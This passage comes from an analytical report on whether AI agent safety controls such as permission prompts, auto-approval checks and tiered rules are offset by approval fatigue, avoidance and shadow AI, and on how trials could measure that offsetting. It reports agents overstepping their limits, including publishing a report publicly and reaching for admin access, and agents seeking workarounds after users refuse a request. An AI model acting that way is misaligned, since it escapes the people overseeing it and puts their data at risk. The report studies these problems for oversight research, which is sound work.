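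Setting a minimum for the developer as well can prevent this loss of safety. If the developer must invest at least 0.5, it can no longer leave everything to the specialist, and safety returns to 1. But with a minimum of 0.1, the developer earns 0.79 by investing only that much, more than the 0.75 it would earn by investing 0.5, so safety stays at 0.8. The developer prefers to invest 0.5 only when its minimum exceeds about 0.22. A later version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* confirms that weak rules can backfire even when they bind both firms, but finds no backfiring when they bind the developer alone.

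Stronger rules on both firms can leave everyone better off. With floors of 0.6 and 1.2, safety rises to 1.2 and each firm earns 0.84. The firms could not reach this result just by promising to do more. If the developer voluntarily raised safety to 0.6, the specialist would still add only 0.5, leaving the developer with 1.1 − 0.36 = 0.74, slightly less than it earned without the deal. The rules let each firm invest more without worrying that the other will take advantage.

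The model is theoretical, and several of its assumptions make backfiring more likely. It treats safety as one quantity that either firm can add to, but the retailer's vendor may be unable to train a model to resist hidden instructions if the developer has not done so. It also assumes that both firms know each other's costs and that regulators catch every violation. A developer that sells to thousands of firms, few of them subject to the rule, would lose revenue from the others if it cut its safety work. The risk of backfiring seems greatest when a light rule covers most of a developer's customers and concerns work that either side could do, such as testing for common kinds of fraud.

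A low tier can easily become a rule of that kind, because it typically requires less than careful deployers already do. Suppose the retailer's vendor has been testing every release for fraud, and a new low-tier checklist requires the retailer to run a short test itself. The vendor might then drop its longer test. The retailer could guard against this by requiring the vendor's testing in their contract, if it can check that the vendor runs the tests.

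## Heavy controls: are approvals skipped or avoided?

At Gartner's third level of autonomy, a person must approve every action an agent takes. For the retailer, that could mean a clerk answering several hundred requests a day, nearly all for refunds that are clearly fine. The clerk might stop reading the requests (approval fatigue) or find a way to stop receiving them. Either response would make a strict tier less safe than it appears. The most detailed data again come from programmers who use coding agents.

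### Prompts that people approve or switch off

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. The company thinks many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

If nearly all requests are safe, even a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 990, or 99%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97% and lets through nearly all of the dangerous ones. The careless reviewer has the lower approval rate, so the rate is little help in judging how careful a reviewer is unless we also know how many requests were dangerous and which ones the reviewer refused.

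Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing permission, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

Some standing permissions are sensible, such as a rule that lets a code formatter run without a prompt that nobody needed, and Anthropic built the setting for that purpose. But Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect. If those are shares of the people who wrote rules, about half of them wrote very broad ones, but if they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule did.

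Writing a broad rule to get rid of approval prompts is avoidance. The agent no longer has to ask, so in practice it works at Gartner's fourth level without the continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs that level requires. The retailer's clerk could create such a rule in one click if the approval screen had a box marked "always allow refunds".

If the sessions that began without approval prompts were as dangerous as the rest, switching the prompts off would remove a quarter of the benefit of approvals, which is an offset share of 25%. The true share could be lower if people mostly switched prompts off in isolated copies of their code, or higher if they did so for long jobs left unattended.

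*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear, and a few reports had both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even when the script contains harmful code, so a user could read the whole prompt and still approve it. These reports cannot show how often approvals work, because people rarely report files they saved by clicking "no".

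### A planted dangerous command

To find out whether people were reading the permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

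Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The rest of the table can be calculated from Anthropic's figures on how often the testers or the check caught a command that the other missed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
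| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command in addition to the automated check, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. A person who saw only the doubtful cases might read them more carefully, or less carefully because they trusted the check.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like complacency, since nobody had changed a setting or given the agent more work. If the early rate is the baseline for unchanged behaviour, the approvals lost 12 of their 17 percentage points of protection, an offset share of about 71%.

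Even so, testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands near the start, before they had seen many prompts, so offsetting does not explain most of their misses. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened in somebody else's test project. Fewer prompts would help with fatigue but would do little about either problem.

Some of the later decline may also come from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of that command at random. If it did not, the late group could contain more people who click quickly, since they would get through 50 prompts sooner.

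This was a vendor's own study of a feature it was about to make the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing by approving. A programmer whose own database was at risk might look more carefully. The commands may also have been easy for the automated check to catch, because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous ones. The check did somewhat worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In the same tests it stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it did not achieve its results by blocking everything.

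The software developer Simon Willison finds the evidence of fatigue convincing and agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wants more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about hidden instructions. Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm, which would depend less on either kind of reviewer.

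### Harm in real sessions

The rates of serious unrequested harm given earlier, 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, come from flagged sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic took the sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade each one on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The rate was also higher under manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

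These sessions were real work, so the programmers had something to lose. But they chose which mode to use, and some use manual approval for their most dangerous work, as Kunsman does at Gusto. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore offer more chances to do serious damage.

That could produce the whole difference. Suppose 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions contain serious harm, in both modes. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the automatic ones involve live systems, the overall rates would be about 6.3% and 2.4%, although neither mode is safer. These proportions are invented, and such a large difference in the type of work may be unlikely. Anthropic could test the explanation by comparing the two modes only on sessions that touched live systems.

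The comparison also gives little evidence about why people let the harmful actions through. A user may have been tired, in a hurry or misled by an obscure command, and only the first is approval fatigue.

### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference makes it harder to blame the 97% approval rate for those requests on general carelessness.

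One likely reason is that a plan gives people more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and side-by-side comparisons of file changes are the most informative, but most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. In the survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues also found that those who inspected such comparisons when reviewing code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to customers' data. The survey can't show that the comparisons caused the difference, since those developers may simply be more careful.

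Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design or realising that they described the task badly. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because the agent hasn't started, while refusing a command halfway through can stall the whole job. So the 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous one.

Still, the contrast is a reason to try fewer, more consequential reviews. Suppose the retailer recalls a jacket that 200 customers bought. Instead of sending the clerk 200 requests, the agent could submit one plan that lists the orders, caps each refund at the price paid and sends the money only to the original cards. The clerk could spend ten minutes reviewing the plan, or three seconds per refund, and would be more likely to notice if the list included customers who had bought a different jacket.

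A plan cannot cover what the agent does when something goes wrong, and Anthropic describes such cases from its own offices. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Another, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to use a role with full administrative control. A reviewer could have approved "share the report" or "set up billing access" with no sign that the agent would do these things. The automated check stopped both attempts.

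Salerno and colleagues also report that agents can go beyond their task while staying within their permissions, and that they look for a workaround after a user refuses a request. Plan review therefore needs to be backed by an enforced limit. In the recall, the payment system should reject any refund to an order or card that the approved plan does not list, whatever reason the agent gives.

### Approvals that people did read

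The strongest evidence that approvals can still protect users comes from Yan's experiment with a simulated day. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the user's request. They allowed 94% of the actions that the task required, so they were not refusing at random.

Their decisions depended on what the agent tried to do. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which was unrequested but unlikely to do harm. Only 12 let it read private messages, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, they blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

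In the group with automated review, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the person. It referred all seven of the unrequested actions, but people then blocked them only 53.9% of the time. A system that blocked everything it flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the task required. The groups were too small for the difference between 59.6% and 53.9% to mean much.

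Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. A lack of stakes can't fully explain the testers' results, because Yan's participants had nothing real at stake either. Yan's participants weren't programmers, but they read plain-language descriptions instead of technical commands. They also saw only 18 requests, seven of them out of bounds, which gave them more reason to keep looking than one bad prompt in a long session would. The studies also counted different things, since Anthropic's testers had to catch a clearly dangerous command, while Yan's participants had to catch requests such as an unrequested purchase of travel insurance.

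The retailer's clerk partly resembles both groups. "Refund $140 for a coat that the customer has not returned" is easy to understand, but the clerk may see only one such mistake in several hundred requests. The results from Yan and Anthropic together suggest that the clerk could catch the mistake but will often miss it by the afternoon.

Human reviewers do stop some dangerous actions. Anthropic collected some of its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action the agent proposed. The automated check missed about nine of the 52. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and calls the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". These cases don't show how many programmers review that carefully.

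### Unapproved AI at work

Staff can also avoid a burdensome control by using an agent their employer hasn't approved, a practice known as "shadow AI". Gartner claims that overly strict rules encourage this. Testing that claim requires comparing workplaces with strict and relaxed rules, but most surveys only count how many people break the rules.

Surveys find that many workers use AI in ways their employers have not approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Other estimates vary widely. Butler (2026), writing for Thomson Reuters, reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools that their organisation has not sanctioned, while Hale (2026), in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, puts the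 figure at two thirds for workers in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* repeats Microsoft's figure of 71% for UK employees.

Several of these numbers come from companies that sell AI or related services, and they are weak evidence even of how common the practice is. Unapproved use is also not always hidden from managers. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 57% of a group of employees who used unapproved tools said their direct managers knew and supported it. In those cases, the manager and the IT department disagreed about the rule.

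The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) shares Gartner's concern. It said in September 2026 that employees often turn to unauthorised tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or too restrictive, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'*. The agency did not test this judgement, and the reasons it gives call for different remedies. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, which analyses written answers from physicians, finds that they used unauthorised AI mainly because their organisations offered no approved, accessible alternative. A hospital could fix that by supplying a tool, without relaxing its rules on using AI.

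The effect of bans is hard to test because bans are rare. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, and only about 6% had employers who banned chatbots. In *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, 63 of 766 respondents reported a ban, so any percentage based on that group has a margin of error of up to 12 points.

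A simple comparison of firms with and without bans could also confuse cause and effect. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it found that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. If other employers also ban tools in response to risky use, firms with bans will tend to be those whose staff were already taking risks, even if the bans work.

In the Danish data, employers appear to influence how much people use AI. Among workers whose employers gave no encouragement, tools or training, 41% had used a chatbot at work. The figure was 76% among those whose employers encouraged use but provided no tools or training. A ban could therefore keep total use well below the level expected with encouragement, although all remaining use would break the rules.

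Suppose 76 of a company's 100 employees would use AI if encouraged, and 41 would use it under a ban. The 41 is a generous guess at what a ban would achieve, because it comes from workplaces without initiatives, most of which had probably not banned anything. The ban would reduce total risk unless each person using an unapproved tool posed more than about 1.85 times the risk of a person using an approved one. That could easily happen if the approved tool keeps customer data inside the company and the free one does not. Counting only rule-breakers would make the ban look like a failure whether or not it reduced total risk.

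The closest thing to a causal test is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on 1 April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France before and after that date. Among programmers who listed an organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a new version of a program fell by about half in Italy over the first two working days, then recovered. Italians' use of tools that get around internet blocks rose over the same days. *Beyond Code* (2025) finds that searches for such tools returned to their earlier level after the ban ended.

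This is good evidence that a strict rule can quickly cause avoidance. But the figures on these tools cover all internet users in Italy, so they can't show how many programmers got around the ban or how many just worked without ChatGPT. A national ban also differs from an employer's rule, since an employer can offer staff another tool and dismiss those who break the rule.

Interviews give a little evidence of how people avoid controls inside companies. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, for whom AI can make inaccessible tools usable. Some of the eight participants whose employers banned generative AI admitted to using it in secret. Another, who was allowed to use it, gave the employer only a "quite generic" description for fear that details would bring restrictions. This resembles the French firms that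 declared 49 employees, since only the report changed. The sample is tiny, and these participants had an unusually strong reason to keep their tools.

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots, which can leak what people type into them but usually can't act. An unapproved agent is more dangerous if it runs under an employee's login, because the retailer's payment system would treat its refunds as the employee's own. Requiring the employee to confirm each payment on a separate device would make it harder for the agent to issue refunds this way, but it would also add another prompt that people might approve without reading.

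### Signs of risk compensation

The broad standing permissions, the disabled prompts and the secret use of AI are all mainly forms of avoidance. The fall in refusals after 50 prompts reflects complacency. None of these studies shows risk compensation.

Growing trust in the agent could explain some of the same behaviour, but Salerno and colleagues caution against assuming this, because people who repeatedly approve requests may be acting from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Even a programmer who switches off the prompts out of trust is responding to the agent's track record, not to the safety the prompts provide.

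Yan's participants who wrote their own rules are the most likely exception, because they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but then one might expect them to report more control over the agent. Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in how much control they felt or how predictable they found the agent. The questionnaire had no direct question about safety, so these results weaken the explanation but don't rule it out.

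Risk compensation seems more likely among managers, who rarely see the approval prompts and may cite them as a reason to let the agent handle larger refunds. Varma, the Gartner analyst, warns in ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* that approvals can degrade under time pressure and create "a false sense of safety". Varma gives no data on how often this happens, and the studies of Claude Code covered the people who answer the prompts, not their managers.

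## How offsetting by deployers could be measured

To calculate an offset share (the part of a control's expected benefit that changed behaviour cancels), researchers need to know how much harm the control would have prevented if behaviour had stayed the same. They can't learn this from existing records of agent use, mainly because too many things change at once. For example, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it also stopped charging the affected subscribers for the automated check. It had recently strengthened the check, cutting the share of synthetic attacks missed from 12% to 7%. Users were also gaining experience and moving to newer models. If they handed more work to agents that autumn, any of these changes could be the reason.

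Serious incidents are also rare, and many deployers would not know if one occurred. Only 41 of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

### Assigning controls to teams at random

The most direct test is to assign a control to teams at random. A retailer with many refund teams could record their work for two months, then give a randomly chosen half a fraud filter immediately and the rest the same filter a year later. Managers in both groups would remain free to change how many claims the agent handles, what it may do and how closely staff review its work. Fixing any of these would prevent the offsetting that the researchers wanted to measure.

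At the end of the year, they would compare the total harm from all of each team's agents, since managers may have added claims or moved risks to other agents. Teams that switched the filter off would still count in the group that received it, because excluding them would leave avoidance out of the result.

The lottery should cover whole teams because one manager usually sets the permissions for everyone on a team, and clerks who sit together talk about their tools.

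HIV researchers have used a similar design. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) describes the PROUD trial, which offered a daily pill that prevents HIV (PrEP) to 275 patients immediately and to 269 others after a year. Patients knew whether they were taking it, so the result included the effect of any change in behaviour. During the first year there were five infections in the immediate group and 21 in the deferred group, so any compensation was too small to cancel the protection. The groups reported similar numbers of sexual partners, though there was marginal evidence that more patients on PrEP had unprotected sex with ten or more people.

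It is hard to justify delaying a safeguard that people would otherwise get. *Do Women Using Long-Acting Reversible Contraception Reduce Condom Use?* makes this point about contraceptives that are already part of normal care. A retailer that can install its filter for only a few teams at a time avoids most of the problem, because some teams would have to wait anyway.

### Introducing a control department by department

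That retailer could also use the rollout as an experiment. It would put its departments in random order, add the filter to one more department every few months, and compare departments with and without it in the same month. A new model or a busy holiday season would then affect both groups.

Suppose the clothing department gets the filter in March, and by August its agent handles 1,400 claims a month instead of 1,000. Over the same months, the electronics department, which still has no filter, grows from 1,000 claims a month to 1,250. About 250 of clothing's 400 extra claims then probably had other causes, which leaves roughly 150 to attribute to the filter. Comparing clothing only with its own earlier figures would mean attributing all 400 to the filter. With only two departments, the estimate of 150 would be a guess, because electronics may have had its own reasons to grow.

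The random order matters because companies tend to start with the department that is most eager or losing the most money. Managers who know the filter is coming may also expand early, which would make its effect look smaller. The last department to get the filter has the least time to adjust, so the study should continue for several months after the rollout ends.

Anthropic's change of default was a rollout of this kind, though not a random one. New sessions on most individual and team plans switched to auto mode on 14 August, while large companies on the Enterprise plan still had to choose it. Anthropic could compare the two groups before and after that date. But large companies may have been changing their use of agents for other reasons, and only customers on the plans that switched stopped paying for the check. The charge was small, so the price change probably matters less than the difference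 between customers.

### Comparing agents on either side of a tier boundary

Where a scheme is already in force, researchers may not be able to randomise anything. If a score decides each agent's tier, they can still compare agents just above and below the boundary. Suppose agents that score 60 or more out of 100 for risk get strict controls. An agent that scores 59 is probably about as dangerous as one that scores 60, but its deployer faces much lighter rules. Researchers would plot the number of tasks, the permissions and the harm against the score, and look for a jump at 60.

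Comparing agents just above and just below the boundary works only if deployers can't choose which side their agents fall on. French firms clustered at 49 employees to avoid the duties that began at 50, and managers could just as easily lower an agent's score from 61 to 59, which would badly distort the comparison. Suppose there are 100 agents just below the boundary and 100 just above it, where strict controls apply. Each group averages four harms per agent a month, and strict controls have no effect. If managers move 25 agents that cause eight harms each from the upper group to the lower one, the lower group averages 4.8 harms and the upper group about 2.7, so strict controls appear to reduce harm by 44%.

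Counting the agents at each score would reveal the problem here, since 125 would fall below the boundary and only 75 above it. The count is also a useful measure of avoidance. To prevent the problem, an auditor could calculate the scores from system logs before anyone announces where the boundary lies. Even without this problem, the comparison would apply only to agents near the boundary, and it would give the combined effect of everything that changes there, such as approvals, audits and spending limits.

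### What to record

All three designs need records that cover every agent a team uses, from before the control changes.

| Record | At the retailer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Claims handled by each agent each month | Staff may bundle several claims into one task |
| Permissions | Every change, with its date and who made it | A permission that the agent never uses adds little risk |
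| Stakes | Payment sizes and access to customer data | An average can hide a few very large payments |
| Review time | Seconds per approval, and the share of planted errors caught | A fast reviewer may be an expert, so the planted errors are essential |
| Unapproved use | Disabled prompts, and agents running under employees' logins | Staff hide it, so an anonymous survey should supplement the logs |
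| Harm | An audit of randomly chosen refunds, plus complaints | Teams that look harder find more |

The last problem affected PROUD. Doctors diagnosed a bacterial sexually transmitted infection in 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the deferred group. The researchers found no evidence of a difference after accounting for how often each group was tested, so the higher rate is not good evidence of riskier behaviour. The retailer should therefore audit the same share of refunds in every group, including groups whose tier normally requires no audit.

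An agent's software can record each payment and permission change without asking anyone. This gives deployers an advantage over medical researchers, who often have to rely on what people say they did. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, a randomised trial in Dakar, found no increase in unprotected sex but had no biological test to check the answers. In the PROUD trial, over a quarter of the participants who later assessed it said its questionnaires made accurate reporting difficult, according to *Acceptability of an open-label wait-listed trial design*.

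### Separating protection from reassurance

A control can change both harm directly and how safe people feel. To separate these effects, researchers can vary the control independently of what people know about it. Suppose the retailer randomly divides its teams into three groups. One has no filter, another has a filter it isn't told about, and the third has the same filter and a full explanation of it. With the invented figures used earlier, the groups would average 10, 5 and 8.4 harms a month, which gives the same offset share of 68%.

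A medical trial that uses a placebo is like a comparison of the first two groups. Patients don't know whether they have the real drug, so the trial's groups have no reason to behave differently. Dunn and Glidden point out that comparing these groups measures the drug's biological effect but can't measure risk compensation.

A filter is harder to keep secret in a company. Even if nobody mentions it, managers may see losses fall, and clerks may become less attentive as fewer bad claims reach them. The hidden-filter group would then already include some offsetting, and the 68% would be too low. A short trial in which managers don't see the loss figures would reduce the first problem, and planted errors would show whether clerks had become less attentive.

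Researchers can also change what people know while leaving their protection alone. In rural Malawi, Godlonton, Munthali and Thornton (2014), in *Responding to Risk*, told some of about 1,200 men, chosen at random, that circumcision reduces HIV transmission. The circumcised men had the same protection whether or not they heard this, so any difference in their behaviour would have come from the information. Godlonton and colleagues found no evidence that the information led circumcised men to have riskier sex. The retailer could similarly tell only some teams about a filter that is already running. It could inform managers in some teams and clerks in others, to learn whether reassurance mostly affects the volume of work or the checking.

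This second kind of experiment raises an ethical problem because it tests whether reassurance makes people careless, and the customers this could harm have not agreed to take part. Telling staff about a filter that doesn't exist would be worse, since they might become less careful when no filter is protecting customers. In experiments on live payments, researchers should give staff only true information about a control that works.

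True information can still mislead. J-PAL's *Circumcision, Information, and HIV Prevention in Malawi* reports that men who took part in the campaign were more likely to believe, wrongly, that circumcision also protects women from HIV, although the campaign had said nothing about women's risk. A clerk who hears about a fraud filter might similarly assume that it prevents wrongful refusals. The retailer should explain what the filter does not cover, check that staff have understood by asking a few questions, and stop the trial if harm passes a limit set in advance.

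A simulation, such as Anthropic's study with planted commands, avoids most of the danger but is somewhat less realistic. In workplace trials, staff should at least know that researchers are studying their use of agents, and their managers should not see individual results.

None of this fully separates risk compensation from the other responses. If informed managers raise the refund limit, they are probably compensating. If clerks in both the informed and uninformed groups catch fewer planted errors over time, complacency is the better explanation. To test for avoidance, the retailer could make the control quicker to use without making it stronger, and see whether unapproved use falls. It would also need its vendor's testing records to detect crowding out.

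### Break-even growth and sample size

Before running a trial, it helps to know how much the number of sessions would have to grow to cancel the gain from the controls. This break-even multiple is the old rate of harm per session divided by the new one. For Anthropic's flagged sessions, used here only as an illustration, it is 6.3% ÷ 2.4%, or about 2.6 times the old number of sessions. If deployers also moved the agent to more valuable systems, so that each harmful session did twice as much damage, about 1.3 times the old number would be enough.

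The break-even point shows whether total harm rose, but not the offset share. The 2.4% rate may already reflect some loss of attention. If the check would have lowered the rate to 2.0% with unchanged behaviour, then 25% more sessions at the 2.4% rate would mean 3.0 harmful sessions per 100 original sessions instead of 2.0, an offset share of 23%.

Detecting changes in rare harms takes a lot of data. Suppose researchers want to know whether a lighter control raises the share of sessions with serious harm from 1% to 1.5%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The usual approximation for the number of sessions in each group is:

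*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ (0.015 − 0.01)² ≈ 7,700*

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. The next bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the difference researchers hope to detect.

This assumes that every session is independent, but sessions from one team share a manager, an agent and a set of habits. If each team contributes 50 sessions and the correlation within teams is 0.05, the researchers must multiply the total by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, which brings it to about 27,000 sessions per group, from more than 500 teams. Even with unlimited sessions from each team, they would need nearly 390 teams per group. The 0.05 is an assumption, and the true figure could well be higher, since developers in Wu and colleagues' survey differed widely in how much autonomy they gave agents.

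Few deployers have 1,000 comparable teams, so a trial that measures serious harm probably needs a vendor with many customers or a group of companies that pool their records. A single company could still study supervision by planting errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch. Assuming the same correlation, it could detect a fall from 80% to 60% with only about 20 teams per group and five planted errors per team.

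### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

Utah is already loosening one control, physician review of AI prescriptions, in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which its AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

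The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives stricter conditions for the first stage and a slower schedule later. Two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews in the second and monthly audits of at least 10% in the third. To leave the first stage, the system's decisions must match physicians' at least 95% of the time, and it must miss none of its "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients who are, for example, pregnant. A severe adverse event would return every prescription to physician review.

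The pilot could help show how supervision changes, because Nolla must report agreement rates, hard stops, escalations to a human and complaints. If physicians object to fewer prescriptions when they review them afterwards, they may be checking less carefully once the patient has the medicine. The state could test this by planting a few wrong recommendations among the cases for review and recording how long physicians spend on each case.

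The pilot has no comparison group, so a change between stages could also come from different patients, a revised system or more experienced physicians. The 95% rule could also mislead. If the state judged the system on 100 cases, a system whose true agreement rate was 92% would still pass about 18% of the time by luck. Its measured rate would then probably fall in the next stage, and the fall could be mistaken for an effect of looser review. Even if the system missed no hard stops in 100 relevant cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

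The pilot provides even less evidence about whether Nolla would take offsetting risks if it were free to. The agreement limits the system to low-risk creams and gels, so Nolla can't respond to good results by prescribing stronger drugs. It could treat more patients, but a new service would probably grow anyway.

An earlier Utah pilot suggests how companies may want to use more freedom. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, and in its first five months physicians judged that 31% of its refusals to renew were overly cautious. The company told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that it can adjust the system to approve more renewals and that it hopes to add drugs once the system has proved safe. Both changes might benefit patients, but they would make later results hard to compare with earlier ones.

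Doctronic's revised agreement is more useful for research because each group of medications now has to reach 250 prescriptions before it can move to lighter review, instead of all groups moving together. Groups still waiting could serve as a comparison for those that have moved, as in a staggered rollout, although commonly prescribed drugs will reach 250 first. For a cleaner test, Utah could randomly select some prescriptions in Nolla's second stage for physicians to approve in advance, and have the same physicians review the rest afterwards.
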